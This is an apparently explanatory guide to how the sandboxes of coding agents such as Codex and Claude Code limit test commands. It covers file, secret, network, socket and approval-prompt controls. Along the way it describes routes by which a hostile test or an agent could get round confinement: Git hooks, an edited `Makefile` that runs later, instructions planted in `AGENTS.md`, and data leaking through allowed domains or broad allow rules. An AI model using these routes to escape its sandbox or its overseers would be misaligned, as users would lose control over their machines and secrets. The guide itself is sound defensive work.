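The fallback may be useful in a container that blocks namespaces but permits Landlock, where OpenAI's standard advice is to turn the sandbox off. It would still keep `make test` from writing outside the workspace or using the network. It appears not to protect `.git`, although the README calls the old design "Landlock + mount protections". The developers removed the mounts in January, and their later announcement presented a read-only `.git` as something that Landlock alone did not offer. It is therefore safest to assume that a command run under the fallback can add a Git hook, and to check `.git/hooks` before committing outside the sandbox.

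## The file access that remains

Even when every part of Codex's sandbox works, `make test` still has a lot of access to Ana's files. The table shows what the default `workspace-write` mode allows on her Linux laptop if she starts Codex in `/home/ana/shop`.

| Files | Read | Create, change or delete |
|---|---|---|
| source code and tests in `/home/ana/shop` | yes | yes |
| `/home/ana/shop/.env`, which holds a database password | yes | yes |
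| `/home/ana/shop/.git` | yes | no |
| `/tmp` | yes | yes |
| `/usr` and `/etc` | yes | no |
| SSH keys in `/home/ana/.ssh` | yes | no |
| photographs and other projects in `/home/ana` | yes | no |

Ordinary file permissions still apply, so the tests can't read root-only files such as `/etc/shadow`. Codex doesn't start in `workspace-write` mode in every folder. OpenAI says Codex recommends that mode for folders under version control and a read-only mode for others, and may stay read-only until the user confirms that she trusts the folder. Read-only mode blocks writes but allows the same reads.

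### Why commands can read almost everything

Development tools read from more places than their users realise. The compiler on Ana's laptop finds its headers under `/usr/include`, but Rust's installer puts a toolchain in the home directory. Git reads `~/.gitconfig`, the package manager npm reads `~/.npmrc`, and a shell reads its start-up files. If Codex hid the home directory, many commands would fail with errors that don't mention a sandbox, and some users would turn the sandbox off. Bolin (2026) writes in *Codex サンドボックスの内部*, the Japanese edition of OpenAI's November engineering post, that the purpose is to let Codex work in the user's existing environment, within limits the user controls.

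Some of the files that tools need also contain secrets. An `.npmrc` file can hold both harmless settings and a token for publishing packages under Ana's name. A file access rule applies to the whole file, so it can't hide the token while leaving the settings readable.

Codex's developers added a way to restrict reading on 11 February 2026, but the commit, which survives in a copy of the code called *Agent IDE*, left full read access as the default. That still appears to have been the default in July. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a user who wants to hide the rest of the disk from a command has to add a rule to the built-in workspace profile. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can also read most of the machine by default, including `~/.ssh` and the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep their credentials, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* as it stood in December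 2026.

Users have objected to this remaining access. *A way to exclude sensitive files*, by mkusaka, asks OpenAI for an ignore file listing paths that the agent must not read or send to the model. *Codex can read sensitive files outside the CWD without approval*, a November 2025 Hacker News post by thomas34298, reports that Codex usually declined a direct request to read an SSH key, although the sandbox would have allowed it. That refusal came from the model, so it doesn't protect against a hostile test that opens the key itself.

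Reading a file harms Ana only if its contents leave her machine, which can happen even with the network turned off. If a test prints a key, Codex normally passes the output to the model, which runs on OpenAI's servers. A test could also copy the key into a source file that Ana later publishes. An SSH key with a good passphrase is of little use to whoever receives it because the file is encrypted, but tokens in settings files and passwords saved in her shell's command history usually aren't encrypted.

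Merikan (2026), in *You better put your Agent in a Sandbox*, suggests asking a coding agent to list every credential it can find, without printing the values. In Merikan's experience, the agent usually lists the common environment variables and a few directories. A short list shouldn't reassure Ana, because it covers only the places the agent searched.

### Refusing reads with a permission profile

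A permission profile is a named set of file and network rules in Codex's settings file. Profiles were still in beta in July 2026. Each file rule gives a path one of three values: `read`, `write` (which includes reading) or `deny`. This profile comes close to Ana's policy for `make test`:

```toml
default_permissions = "shop"

[permissions.shop]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.shop.filesystem]
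":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
glob_scan_max_depth = 4

[permissions.shop.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
"**/.env.*" = "deny"
".github" = "read"
```

The `extends` line bases the profile on the built-in workspace profile, which makes the project and the temporary directories writable and keeps `.git` and `.codex` read-only. If Ana wrote a profile from scratch, she would have to add those protections herself. The `:root` rule hides the whole disk, and `:minimal` makes the places that common tools need, such as `/usr` and `/etc`, visible again. The network stays off because no rule turns it on.

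The last three rules apply inside the project. Two patterns hide files such as `.env`, where many web projects keep passwords. She needs both because `*.env` doesn't match `.env.local`. The `.github` directory can hold instructions for GitHub's build servers, so the profile lets the tests read it but not change it.

When rules overlap, the rule for the more specific path applies, and `deny` overrides other rules for the same path. If Ana also wrote Rust, she could allow reading in `~/.cargo` but deny `~/.cargo/credentials.toml`, the file with her publishing token. The profile would break any test that loads its settings from `.env`, so she would have to give the tests a separate file with harmless values.

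She could instead allow reads everywhere except in `~/.ssh` and a few similar directories. Fewer tools would break, but the list would protect only the secrets she remembered to include. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this weakness in lists of prohibitions.

How well Codex can enforce a profile depends on the operating system:

- On macOS, Seatbelt checks patterns at the moment of access, so they also cover files created later.
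- On Linux and in Windows Subsystem for Linux, bubblewrap can hide only particular files. Codex therefore searches for matches before it starts the command. The `glob_scan_max_depth` setting limits how deep it searches, and files below that depth stay readable. Codex presumably also misses a matching file that another program creates while the command is running.
- Native Windows has the same search and the same limit. The stronger of its two sandboxes runs commands as separate users with fewer privileges. The weaker one can't enforce every combination of readable and writable paths.

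If the sandbox can't enforce a profile, Codex refuses to run the command, which avoids the false confidence that Landlock's best-effort approach can create.

Older settings can still switch the profile off. Unless an administrator has required profiles, Codex ignores `default_permissions` and uses the older modes if any settings file it loads contains `sandbox_mode`, or if Ana starts it with `--sandbox`. A colleague's start-up script that passes `--sandbox workspace-write` would make `.env` readable again. Profiles also don't cover commands Ana has approved to run outside the sandbox, or the separate servers that give Codex extra tools.

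### What the command can destroy

The default mode lets a test delete all of Ana's source code. She could restore whatever she had committed, because the tests can't write in `.git`, but she would lose uncommitted changes and files that Git ignores, such as a local database. That is probably why Codex recommends the read-only mode for folders without version control, where she could lose everything.

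The workspace also includes the temporary directories. Ana's other programs use `/tmp` and run under the same user ID as her tests, so a test can change the files they leave there. She can deny `/tmp` in a profile if her compiler can put its temporary files elsewhere.

Adding directories to the workspace increases the possible damage. OpenAI has published part of the configuration its own staff use, which makes all of `~/development` writable. With a setting like that, a hostile test in one project can alter every other project in the directory. Codex's protection for Git may not cover those projects. OpenAI documents that protection for a `.git` directly inside a writable directory, but here each project's `.git` is one level further down, at a path such as `~/development/blog/.git`. A test could add a hook there, unless Codex protects more than the documentation describes.

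### Writes that take effect later

A hostile test can also use a permitted write to get its code run outside the sandbox. Suppose it adds a line to the project's `Makefile`, which the sandbox allows because the file is in the workspace. When Ana later types `make release` in her own terminal, `make` runs with all her authority, so the added line can read her SSH keys and send them anywhere.

This works because the restrictions apply to a process, not to the files it writes. On Linux, Ana's user ID still owns the changed `Makefile`, and the kernel doesn't record that a confined process wrote to it.

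Ana might run such a file herself, or another program might run it. An editor may run tasks that the project defines. A build server runs the project's scripts after she pushes a commit, often with credentials for publishing the result. For this reason, OpenAI tells users to treat writes to scripts, build steps, package manager hooks, shell start-up files and shared directories as sensitive.

Protected paths remove some of the easiest routes. Codex chose three directories whose contents can take effect without Ana deciding to run anything from them:

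- `.git` holds, besides hooks, a settings file that can name programs for Git to run during ordinary commands.
- `.codex` can hold settings for Codex. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex loads them only if the user trusts the project, but Ana trusts her own.
- `.agents` can hold skills, which are instructions and scripts that coding agents load.

An agent rarely needs to change these directories to write code, so protecting them causes few problems apart from the failed `git commit`. OpenAI documents protection for `.codex` and `.agents` only if they already exist as directories. The Linux helper also blocks missing ones, but Ana can avoid relying on that by creating both directories in advance.

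The same approach can't cover the `Makefile`, because Ana may well ask the agent to edit it. It can't cover the source code either, which she uses the agent to write and will eventually run. Agents change some other files only occasionally, such as an editor's task list, `.devcontainer`, which describes a development container, and `AGENTS.md`, which contains project instructions that Codex reads when it starts. OpenAI's example profile makes `.devcontainer` read-only. `AGENTS.md` isn't on OpenAI's list of protected paths, so a hostile test could leave instructions there for the model to follow in a later session. Commands from that session would still run in the sandbox, unless the instructions led the model to ask for wider access and Ana agreed.

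### What a rule about paths can't decide

When a process opens `/home/ana/shop/tests/cart_test.c` for writing, the kernel can identify the process, the file and the type of access requested. It can enforce rules based on any of these every time, regardless of the model's goal, but it has no information about whether Ana would want the change.

Suppose she asks the agent to fix a failing test. It might correct a rounding error in `cart.c`, or it might delete the line in the test that checks the total. Both changes are writes to files in the project. Even a sandbox that examined the new contents couldn't determine which change was correct, since deleting the check would be right if the expected total was wrong. That depends on what the shop is supposed to charge, which file permissions don't record.

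Whoever reviews the change has to make that judgement. The sandbox helps by preventing the tests from altering the committed history, so `git diff` compares the files with a version the tests haven't touched. But `git diff` omits untracked files, and plain `git status` omits ignored ones, which often include build output. If a test replaced a compiled program in `build/`, Ana could read every line of the diff, find nothing wrong and then run the replacement. `git status --ignored` would list the directory but wouldn't show that the program had changed. She would do better to delete the build output and recompile before running anything outside the sandbox.

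Another way to reduce the delayed risk is to run the results in a sandbox too, which helps even if nobody recognises a malicious edit. Ana could start her own test runs with `codex sandbox linux make test`, and the build server could run tests without holding release credentials.

The kernel enforces whatever boundary Codex gives it. If an error in Codex put too many directories on the writable list, the kernel would enforce that list anyway.

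### Secrets in environment variables

Developers often keep tokens in environment variables, which are named pieces of text that a process passes to the programs it starts. A program reads them from its own memory, without opening a file. A profile that hides `.env` therefore doesn't protect a password that Ana has already loaded from that file into her shell.

Codex has a separate setting for this, `shell_environment_policy`. In the commit that introduced it, *feat*, Codex passed commands only core variables by default, such as `HOME`, `PATH` and `USER`. OpenAI later changed the default to the full environment. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, a third-party guide from April 2026, says that Codex then removes every variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN.

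Filtering by name makes errors in both directions. It removes `GITHUB_TOKEN` even when a command needs it, and according to the guide, the user sees only a message such as "authentication failed", with no hint that Codex removed the variable. It keeps `DATABASE_URL`, which often contains a password, and `PGPASSWORD`, which always does if the developer has set it. Ana's tests need few variables, so she can avoid relying on names by restoring the original default:

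```toml
[shell_environment_policy]
inherit = "core"
```

If Codex runs a command through a login shell, the shell reads Ana's start-up files. If one of them sets `GITHUB_TOKEN`, the command gets the token even though the variable had been removed. OpenAI lists `allow_login_shell = false` as an optional way to harden Codex, and hiding the start-up files with a profile has a similar effect. On Linux, the tests can't recover the variables from the agent's own process because it doesn't appear in the sandbox's `/proc` directory.

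The defaults have changed before, so Ana should check what her version does. She can ask Codex to run `bash -c 'compgen -e'`, which lists the names of the variables the command received. It leaves out their values, which matters because the output goes to the model.

Other products handle these secrets differently. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code inherit all of Claude Code's environment variables, including any secrets, unless the user changes a setting. The sandbox in GitHub's Copilot app is off by default, but it has separate settings for Git credentials and for those of GitHub's command-line tool, as well as a list of denied folders (GitHub, 2026). OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while a set-up script installs the project's dependencies, then removes the secrets before the agent starts work. This is the strongest of these arrangements because later commands can't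 leak a secret that has been removed, but it works only if they don't need the secret.

### Files that are already open

The last kind of access comes through file descriptors that a command inherits. Neither a read-only mount nor a Landlock rule affects a file that Codex already had open for writing when it started the command.

An inherited directory descriptor can be worse, depending on the mechanism. Suppose the tests inherited a descriptor for `/home/ana`. Landlock would stop a test from using it to open `photos/cat.jpg` for writing, because Landlock checks each newly opened file wherever the lookup began. Bubblewrap protects files through the mounts it creates, but a descriptor opened before then still leads to the original, writable mount, so a test could use it to change the photograph or reach `shop/.git`.

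The usual defence is the close-on-exec flag, which makes the kernel close a descriptor when the process executes another program. OpenAI wrote most of Codex in Rust, whose standard library sets this flag on the files and sockets it opens, so Codex's own code is unlikely to leak a descriptor by accident. A leak could still come from a library that opens files in another way, or from the program that started Codex. If Ana's terminal or a wrapper script left a descriptor open without the flag, Codex inherits it and can pass it to the programs it runs, unless Codex closes the descriptor first.

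Commands normally need three descriptors, for input, output and error messages. On Linux, Ana can have Codex run `ls -l /proc/self/fd` to see which ones a command receives. The list should contain those three and one more that `ls` opens to read the directory. Any other entry that points to a file, a directory or a socket is worth investigating.

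## The network access that remains

By default, Codex gives commands no network access, so there is no list of permitted servers to misconfigure. On Linux, `make test` runs in a network namespace with no route to the outside, and a seccomp filter blocks most of the system calls needed to use a socket. On macOS, the Seatbelt profile has no rule that allows a connection. A test that tries to contact any server gets an error.

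The Linux filter's code appears in OpenAI's *feat(linux-sandbox): implement proxy-only egress via TCP-UDS-TCP bridge*, a commit from when bubblewrap was still optional. In the default mode, the filter blocks `connect`, `bind`, `listen`, `accept`, `sendto` and several related calls, along with all of io_uring. Programs may still create Unix-domain sockets, including connected pairs for communicating with their child processes. The filter also allows one receiving call because, according to a code comment, `cargo clippy`, which checks Rust code, needs it for such a pair.

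### When the tests need a package

Suppose Ana adds a JavaScript test to her shop. `make test` now runs npm, which has to download a package from `registry.npmjs.org`. The download fails because the network is off.

Ana could install the packages first and then run the tests offline. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex works this way. Its set-up phase can use the network to install dependencies, and the agent then works offline by default. On Ana's laptop, this method has two drawbacks. Packages can include scripts that npm runs during installation, and if she runs the install command in her own terminal, those scripts have all her authority. The method also fails when the agent needs to add a package halfway through a task.

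Ana would rather allow connections only to `registry.npmjs.org`. The Linux kernel mechanisms can't express this rule because the kernel normally connects to numeric addresses rather than names. Before connecting, npm asks a name server for the registry's address, then passes only that address to `connect`.

A seccomp filter can check only the kind of socket, and Landlock can check only the port. A new network namespace has no outside connection.

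Rules about numeric addresses would not help much either, since large hosting companies serve many sites from the same addresses and change those addresses often. A tool can try to work out a site's name by watching the lookup. Docker's agent sandbox can't recover the name when a program connects to an address without a lookup, so Docker tells users to write a rule for the address instead.

### A proxy outside the sandbox

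Coding agents get around this with a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs, and the sandbox blocks every other route to the network. A client normally tells the proxy the name of the server it wants, so the proxy can compare that name with a list.

On Linux, the command first needs a way to reach the proxy. Codex's proxy listens on the loopback address 127.0.0.1, but the command's network namespace has its own loopback interface, so the same address inside the sandbox leads somewhere else. The documentation of *koda-sandbox 0.3.0*, a library that borrowed Codex's solution, explains how to cross the gap. A Unix-domain socket with a path belongs to the file system, so processes in different network namespaces can still communicate through it. Codex uses such a socket as follows:

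1. Codex starts its proxy outside the sandbox, normally on port 3128.
2. The Linux helper starts a bridge outside the sandbox. The bridge listens on a Unix-domain socket and forwards everything it receives to the proxy.
3. Bubblewrap creates the empty network namespace. Inside it, the helper starts a second bridge, which listens on a local port and forwards everything to the Unix-domain socket.
4. The helper installs a seccomp filter and executes `make`.
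5. When npm starts, it finds the second bridge's address in an environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. It connects there and asks for `registry.npmjs.org`, port 443.
6. The proxy receives the request and checks the name. If the rules allow it, the proxy connects to the registry and passes data in both directions. Otherwise it returns the HTTP error 403 with a header that gives the reason.

If Codex can't set up this route, it doesn't run the command. On macOS the bridges are unnecessary, because one Seatbelt rule can allow connections only to the proxy's local port.

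The environment variable gives programs the proxy's address but doesn't force them to use it. A hostile test that ignores the variable has no route out. Some harmless programs ignore it too. Anthropic, whose Claude Code uses a similar arrangement, warns that plain `ssh` and most database drivers can't connect even to an allowed host. Programs that need UDP can't reach the network from its sandbox either.

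The second bridge runs alongside the tests under Ana's user ID, so a hostile test might try to read or change its memory. According to the commit message shown with *codex-linux-sandbox*, the developers protected the bridges against such inspection in April 2026 and made the filter refuse two system calls that access another process's memory.

A proxy is much less effective without a sandbox. Codex lets administrators apply a list of forbidden domains even to sessions with full access to the machine. OpenAI describes that list as best effort, because a command in such a session may bypass the proxy by using other sockets.

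### Codex's network settings

For the default `workspace-write` mode, Ana could add these lines to her Codex settings:

```toml
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "registry.npmjs.org" = "allow" }
```

She needs both parts. `network_access` determines whether commands have any network access, and `network_proxy` restricts the access they have.

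| `network_access` | `network_proxy` | What `make test` can reach |
|---|---|---|
| off | on or off | no outside server |
| on | off | any server, directly |
| on | on | servers that the domain rules allow, through the proxy |

If Ana forgets `network_access`, npm fails and she notices, but if she forgets the proxy, npm still works and she gets no warning that a hostile test can now contact any server on the internet.

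A command with unrestricted network access can probably reach more than the internet. In the commit that added the bridges, Codex installs no network filter for a command with full network access and no proxy. That filter also kept the tests away from Docker's socket. Such a command also shares the machine's own network, so it can reach services that listen only on loopback, such as a development database.

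Permission profiles have their own network rules, and Codex doesn't combine profiles with the older settings. If Ana uses the `shop` profile, she has to put the rules under `[permissions.shop.network]`. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, setting `enabled = true` there gives commands network access but does not by itself start the proxy. Ana can test the rules by asking Codex to run `curl https://example.com`. If the page arrives without a request for approval, the rules aren't working.

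Domain rules can use four kinds of pattern:

- `npmjs.org` matches only that name.
- `*.npmjs.org` matches names below it, such as `registry.npmjs.org`, but not `npmjs.org` itself.
- `**.npmjs.org` matches both.
- `*` matches every public host. Codex accepts it only in allow rules, and OpenAI advises treating it as broad network access.

Without allow rules, the proxy refuses every outside destination. When an allow rule and a deny rule both match, the deny rule takes precedence, even if the allow rule is more specific. In a permission profile's file rules, however, a narrower rule can reopen part of a forbidden directory.

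A deny rule can be useful even for a host that no allow rule covers. OpenAI (2026) published network settings that its own staff use. The settings allow `login.microsoftonline.com` and `*.openai.com`, forbid `pastebin.com` (where anybody can post text), and require approval for unfamiliar domains. According to the README in OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy*, an approval can make up for a missing allow rule but can't override a deny rule. The deny rule therefore prevents staff from opening `pastebin.com` by approving a request too quickly.

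### Private addresses

By default, the proxy also blocks connections to Ana's own machine and to private networks. Servers on an office network often give access to anyone who can reach them, and on many cloud machines a program can get credentials from a special local address. Ana can make an exception for `localhost` or an exact numeric address, but not with a wildcard rule. If a permitted name resolves to a private address, the proxy still blocks the connection.

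This default blocks some legitimate uses, such as reaching a company's internal package registry. Ana could set `allow_local_binding = true`, which removes the restriction on private addresses. Since April 2026, the setting has also let commands on macOS send name lookups directly to outside servers on port 53, without going through the proxy. OpenAI turns the setting on for its own staff so that Codex can use services on `localhost`.

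Claude Code's proxy, by contrast, refuses a permitted name if it resolves only to the user's own machine or to the link-local range that cloud credential services use. It still allows a permitted name on an office network. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address a permitted name resolved to.

### What a domain list leaves open

The owner of a domain controls the address that its name servers return, and can change it between lookups. A hostile owner might give a public address when the proxy checks the name and a private one when it connects, an attack called DNS rebinding. Codex looks up each name before allowing it, and refuses the connection if the lookup fails, times out or returns an address that isn't public. OpenAI says this reduces the risk without eliminating it. To eliminate it, the proxy would have to connect only to the address it checked.

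The broader the list, the greater the danger. If Ana allows only `registry.npmjs.org`, an attacker has to tamper with the DNS answers for that name, but if she allows `*`, the attacker can use any domain they register. OpenAI recommends that users who may face hostile name servers also restrict network access at a lower level, such as with a firewall.

There is a second problem even if every name leads to the right server. According to OpenAI's documentation, domain rules don't establish whether an allowed destination is trustworthy. Many reputable sites also accept uploads from anyone with an account. *Sandboxing Coding Agents* (Holloran, 2026) notes that network isolation controls where data can go, but not which data goes there. If the tests can read a secret and send data to a site that stores it, the secret can leave even when the sandbox works correctly.

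GitHub is the hardest case, because many tools download from it and anyone can publish on it. Docker includes `github.com` in an example policy meant to allow only package repositories, which is reasonable because some packages do come from GitHub. Anthropic warns, also reasonably, that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` can let data leave. Ana's test needs only the npm registry, `registry.npmjs.org`, which Holloran regards as a much smaller channel than `*.github.com`. Data could still leave through the registry, because developers also publish packages to it, so Ana should keep her publishing token away from the tests.

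Most web traffic is also encrypted, which limits what the proxy can check. To open an encrypted connection, npm sends the proxy the registry's name and port. The proxy then relays data it can't read, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload or confirm that the client is using the server it named. Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach hosts outside the list.

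A proxy can decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. Programs in the sandbox must trust a certificate that the proxy's operator created, and the proxy can read every password and token that passes through it. Anthropic recommends a custom proxy of this kind to users who need stronger guarantees. Codex's proxy can also decrypt traffic, but the option is off by default in the README from April 2026.

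Codex also has a "limited" mode, which permits only the three HTTP methods that normally read from a server. According to one passage in the README, the proxy blocks encrypted connections in this mode unless it can decrypt them, but according to another, it lets them through without checking the method. Ana shouldn't rely on this mode to prevent uploads until she has tested which is true of her version.

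Claude Code can use decryption to protect credentials. If Ana masks an access token, her tests receive only a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real token into requests to hosts she has named. A hostile test can't steal the token because it never receives it, but it can still use it in requests to those hosts. A token that only permits downloads is therefore safer than one that also permits publishing.

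Codex can log each decision the proxy makes, with the host, the port and the reason, which helps administrators find problems afterwards. The developers left full web addresses out of these logs because the addresses can contain private data. An administrator can therefore see that a command contacted an unexpected host, but not what it sent.

### Local sockets lend out authority

Connecting to a local Unix-domain socket can give a command more power than an internet connection would, because the program at the other end, such as Docker's service or `ssh-agent`, acts with its own authority. Programs on a Linux desktop also request services from each other over a message bus, and some of those services can start programs outside the sandbox. The mounts and filters around `make test` don't apply to the programs that handle these requests.

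According to Anthropic, Windows Subsystem for Linux starts Windows programs by passing the request from the Linux side to Windows over a Unix-domain socket. A user who gives sandboxed commands access to every such socket therefore also lets them launch Windows programs.

The mechanisms differ in how precisely they can restrict local sockets:

| Mechanism | Sockets with abstract names | Sockets with a path |
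|---|---|---|
| Linux network namespace | separates those inside from those outside | no effect |
| seccomp | all Unix-domain sockets or none | all Unix-domain sockets or none |
| Landlock, on a recent kernel | all those from outside the sandbox or none | chosen files or directories |
| Seatbelt | don't exist on macOS | chosen paths |

Codex's default Linux filter lets a program create a Unix-domain socket but not connect it to a service. With the proxy on, the filter has to allow `connect` so that npm can reach the bridge. It can't read the address to tell the bridge from Docker, so it blocks programs from creating Unix-domain sockets, including connected pairs. Tools such as `cargo clippy` that use these pairs will probably fail in this mode.

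The proxy mode should, however, let Ana's tests connect to their own local servers, which the default mode prevents. Its filter permits internet sockets, so a test should be able to start a web server on port 8080 and connect to it inside the namespace. If she turns on both network settings and allows no domains, her tests should be able to do this and still reach nothing outside.

Blocking every local socket can push users towards letting sandboxed programs read their SSH key files, which is riskier than giving them access to `ssh-agent`. Apache Magpie, whose troubleshooting guide covers Claude Code, found that on Linux the filter blocks any Unix-domain socket before the kernel checks its path, so no file rule can make `ssh-agent` available. Git can still log in to a server over SSH if it can read the key file, but a hostile test that can read the file can copy an unencrypted key and keep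 it. With `ssh-agent`, the test could use the key only while it could reach the agent. Ana would do better to run `git push` herself, outside the sandbox.

Some tools need a particular Unix socket, so Codex has an allowlist of sockets, which is empty by default. In April 2026, the proxy forwarded requests to these sockets only on macOS and rejected them on other systems. *Improve macOS Seatbelt network and unix socket handling* (viyatb-oai, 2026) replaced a general rule about socket paths with separate permissions to create a socket, listen on it and connect to it. For sockets on the allowlist, commands receive only permission to connect.

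Landlock's rules for sockets with a path could bring similar precision to Linux. A launcher that relied on them would have to relax its seccomp filter. On an older kernel, which lacks the rules, this would leave every socket with a path accessible.

Neither an allowlist nor a Landlock rule limits what the service does once a command has connected to it. Before Ana allows a socket, she has to consider what a hostile test could make the program listening on it do.

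Services on ordinary local ports need the same care. On macOS, Claude Code has a setting that lets commands listen on ports and connect to any port on `localhost`. Anthropic's example is a debugger that requires no password. A sandboxed command could connect to it and use it to act outside the sandbox.

### Web search and other outside tools

Even if `make test` has no network access, the model may still be able to read the web. Codex's web search is a separate tool, not a command in the sandbox, so neither the network namespace nor the domain rules apply to it. Ana controls it with its own setting:

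```toml
web_search = "disabled"   # the alternatives are "cached" and "live"
```

Codex's web search defaults to `cached`, which returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching the pages. With `live`, the model can read current pages, and this becomes the default if a user starts Codex with full access to the machine. The main danger is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions that somebody has hidden in a page. A cache makes it harder for an attacker to put a new page in front of the model during a task, but the index can contain hostile pages too, and OpenAI tells users to treat cached results as untrusted. OpenAI permits only cached search for its own staff.

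Claude Code's fetching tool also runs outside its sandbox, and the list of domains for sandboxed commands doesn't limit it. But if Ana permanently allows the tool to fetch pages from a documentation site, Claude Code normally lets sandboxed commands connect to that site too. A test can then send data to a site she trusted as reading material.

Codex also has separate controls for its browser tools, its connections to other online services, and its Model Context Protocol servers, which give a model extra tools. Ana's domain rules don't restrict an issue tracker that she has connected to Codex. If she wants the agent to contact only its own model, she has to keep commands offline, turn off web search and disconnect these services.

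## Other coding agents, approval prompts and test results

Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot confine commands with the same kernel mechanisms as Codex: Seatbelt on macOS, and bubblewrap or Landlock together with seccomp on Linux. Claude Code and Copilot leave the sandbox off until the user turns it on. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the four agents in October, using their makers' documentation. The table adds nono, an open-source launcher that starts whichever agent the user chooses under Landlock or Seatbelt.

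| Tool | Sandbox on by default | Network access for commands | Operating systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | yes | off | macOS, Linux, Windows |
| Claude Code | no | only through a proxy, with no domains allowed at first | macOS, Linux, WSL2 |
| Cursor | yes, in the recommended mode | common package sources only | macOS, Linux, WSL2 |
| Copilot | no | adjustable; a local proxy enforces the choice on macOS and Linux | macOS, Linux, Windows 11 |
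| nono | yes, for any agent started through it | the user can restrict it, with careful configuration | macOS, Linux, WSL2 |

Like Codex and Claude Code, Cursor lets commands read files outside the project without asking, but the limits on writing are tighter. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can write to the working directory, directories the user has added and a temporary directory that Claude Code sets aside for it. Codex makes the shared `/tmp` writable, so Claude Code's default better protects the temporary files of Ana's other programs.

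According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox if bubblewrap is missing, even when the user has turned the sandbox on. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true makes it exit instead. Without that setting, Ana would probably notice the problem because approval prompts would come back, since Claude Code skips them only for sandboxed commands. A user who has turned off all prompts wouldn't see this change. On Linux, the seccomp filter that blocks Unix-domain sockets is a separate, optional package. Without it, a sandboxed test can still connect to Docker's socket if Ana can.

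Copilot's network protection is weaker on Windows because it relies on programs to respect their proxy settings. OpenAI's first Windows prototype for Codex took much the same approach, which Wiesen calls "advisory". OpenAI replaced it with firewall rules.

### Asking to leave the sandbox

Before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, Windows users had to approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or give Codex full access. With a sandbox, Codex asks for approval only when a command needs access to something outside it.

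Suppose `make test` fails because npm can't download a package. The model may then propose running the same command outside the sandbox. If Ana agrees, the command can read her SSH keys and write in `.git` as well as download the package. She would often do better to refuse, add the package registry to the allowed domains and let the agent try again. When a domain is missing from the allowed list, Claude Code shows a separate prompt for the domain and keeps the command in the sandbox.

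Codex's approval policy determines when it asks:

- `on-request`, the usual setting, lets Codex ask when it wants to go beyond the sandbox.
- `never` turns off the prompts. With the sandbox on, a command that needs more access simply fails. With the sandbox off as well, nothing stops the command.
- `granular` lets the user choose which kinds of prompt still appear, and Codex rejects the other requests automatically.

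A fourth policy, `untrusted`, made Codex request approval before running any command not on a list of harmless ones. Blake Crosley's *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026) traces its removal to version 0.149.0, released on 20 August. Codex now won't start if a settings file still specifies `untrusted`, which is safer than silently switching to another policy.

Users who want a prompt for particular commands can write rules. This one makes Codex ask every time it wants to push commits to a server:

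```python
prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "push"], decision = "prompt")
```

The other possible decisions are `forbidden`, which blocks the command, and `allow`, which runs it outside the sandbox without asking. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest.

An `allow` rule can undo the sandbox. If Ana allowed every command that begins with `python`, the agent could write any program and run it with all her authority. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had done this. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions off.

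Longer prefixes don't necessarily solve the problem. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise prefixes and gives `cargo test` as an example, but that command compiles and runs the project's own code. Because the agent can edit that code, a rule allowing the command lets the agent run code of its choice outside the sandbox. The rules OpenAI published from its own settings are safer because they allow commands that only look things up, such as viewing a proposed change on GitHub.

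Claude Code has a similar problem. It still prompts for approval of some commands inside the sandbox, such as `make CC=clang`, because setting `CC` could change which program runs. Anthropic suggests the rule `Bash(make *)` to stop that prompt. The rule also matches `make test`, and a rule that approves a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox. If the tests fail inside the sandbox, Claude Code may therefore rerun them with Ana's full authority without asking her. She can prevent this by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false.

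### How well people review actions

Rules like these are tempting because prompts are tiresome, and people don't read every one. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) reports a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure is self-reported and doesn't measure how often this led to harm, but it suggests that careful code review is a poor guide to how carefully someone answers prompts.

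Another way to reduce prompts is to let one answer cover later requests. Codex users can approve a type of action for a whole session. NVIDIA calls "allow-once / run-many" inadequate in its security guidance. For example, even if Ana reads the `Makefile` before she approves `make test`, the agent or a hostile test can change the file before the next run.

### Letting a model answer the prompts

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a second Codex agent answers the approval requests that would otherwise go to the user. The sandbox stays the same. The reviewer receives the conversation, the relevant tool output and the exact action, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only checks. If it denies a request, the first agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way or ask the user rather than look for a workaround. Codex ends the turn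 after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. They illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| went to the reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
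| went to the reviewer, which denied them, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| went to the reviewer, which denied them, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The factor of 200 compares two ways of answering requests under the same sandbox, so it doesn't measure how many prompts the sandbox prevents. The first row gives a better idea of that, because about 93% of the actions needed no approval. Without a sandbox, a user who insisted on approving every action would have faced 10,000 prompts instead of 720. The ratios depend on the work, and OpenAI's engineers may have set up their sandboxes better than most users do.

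The table also helps explain why people stop reading prompts. A person who answered all 720 requests and agreed with the reviewer would have refused about one in a hundred.

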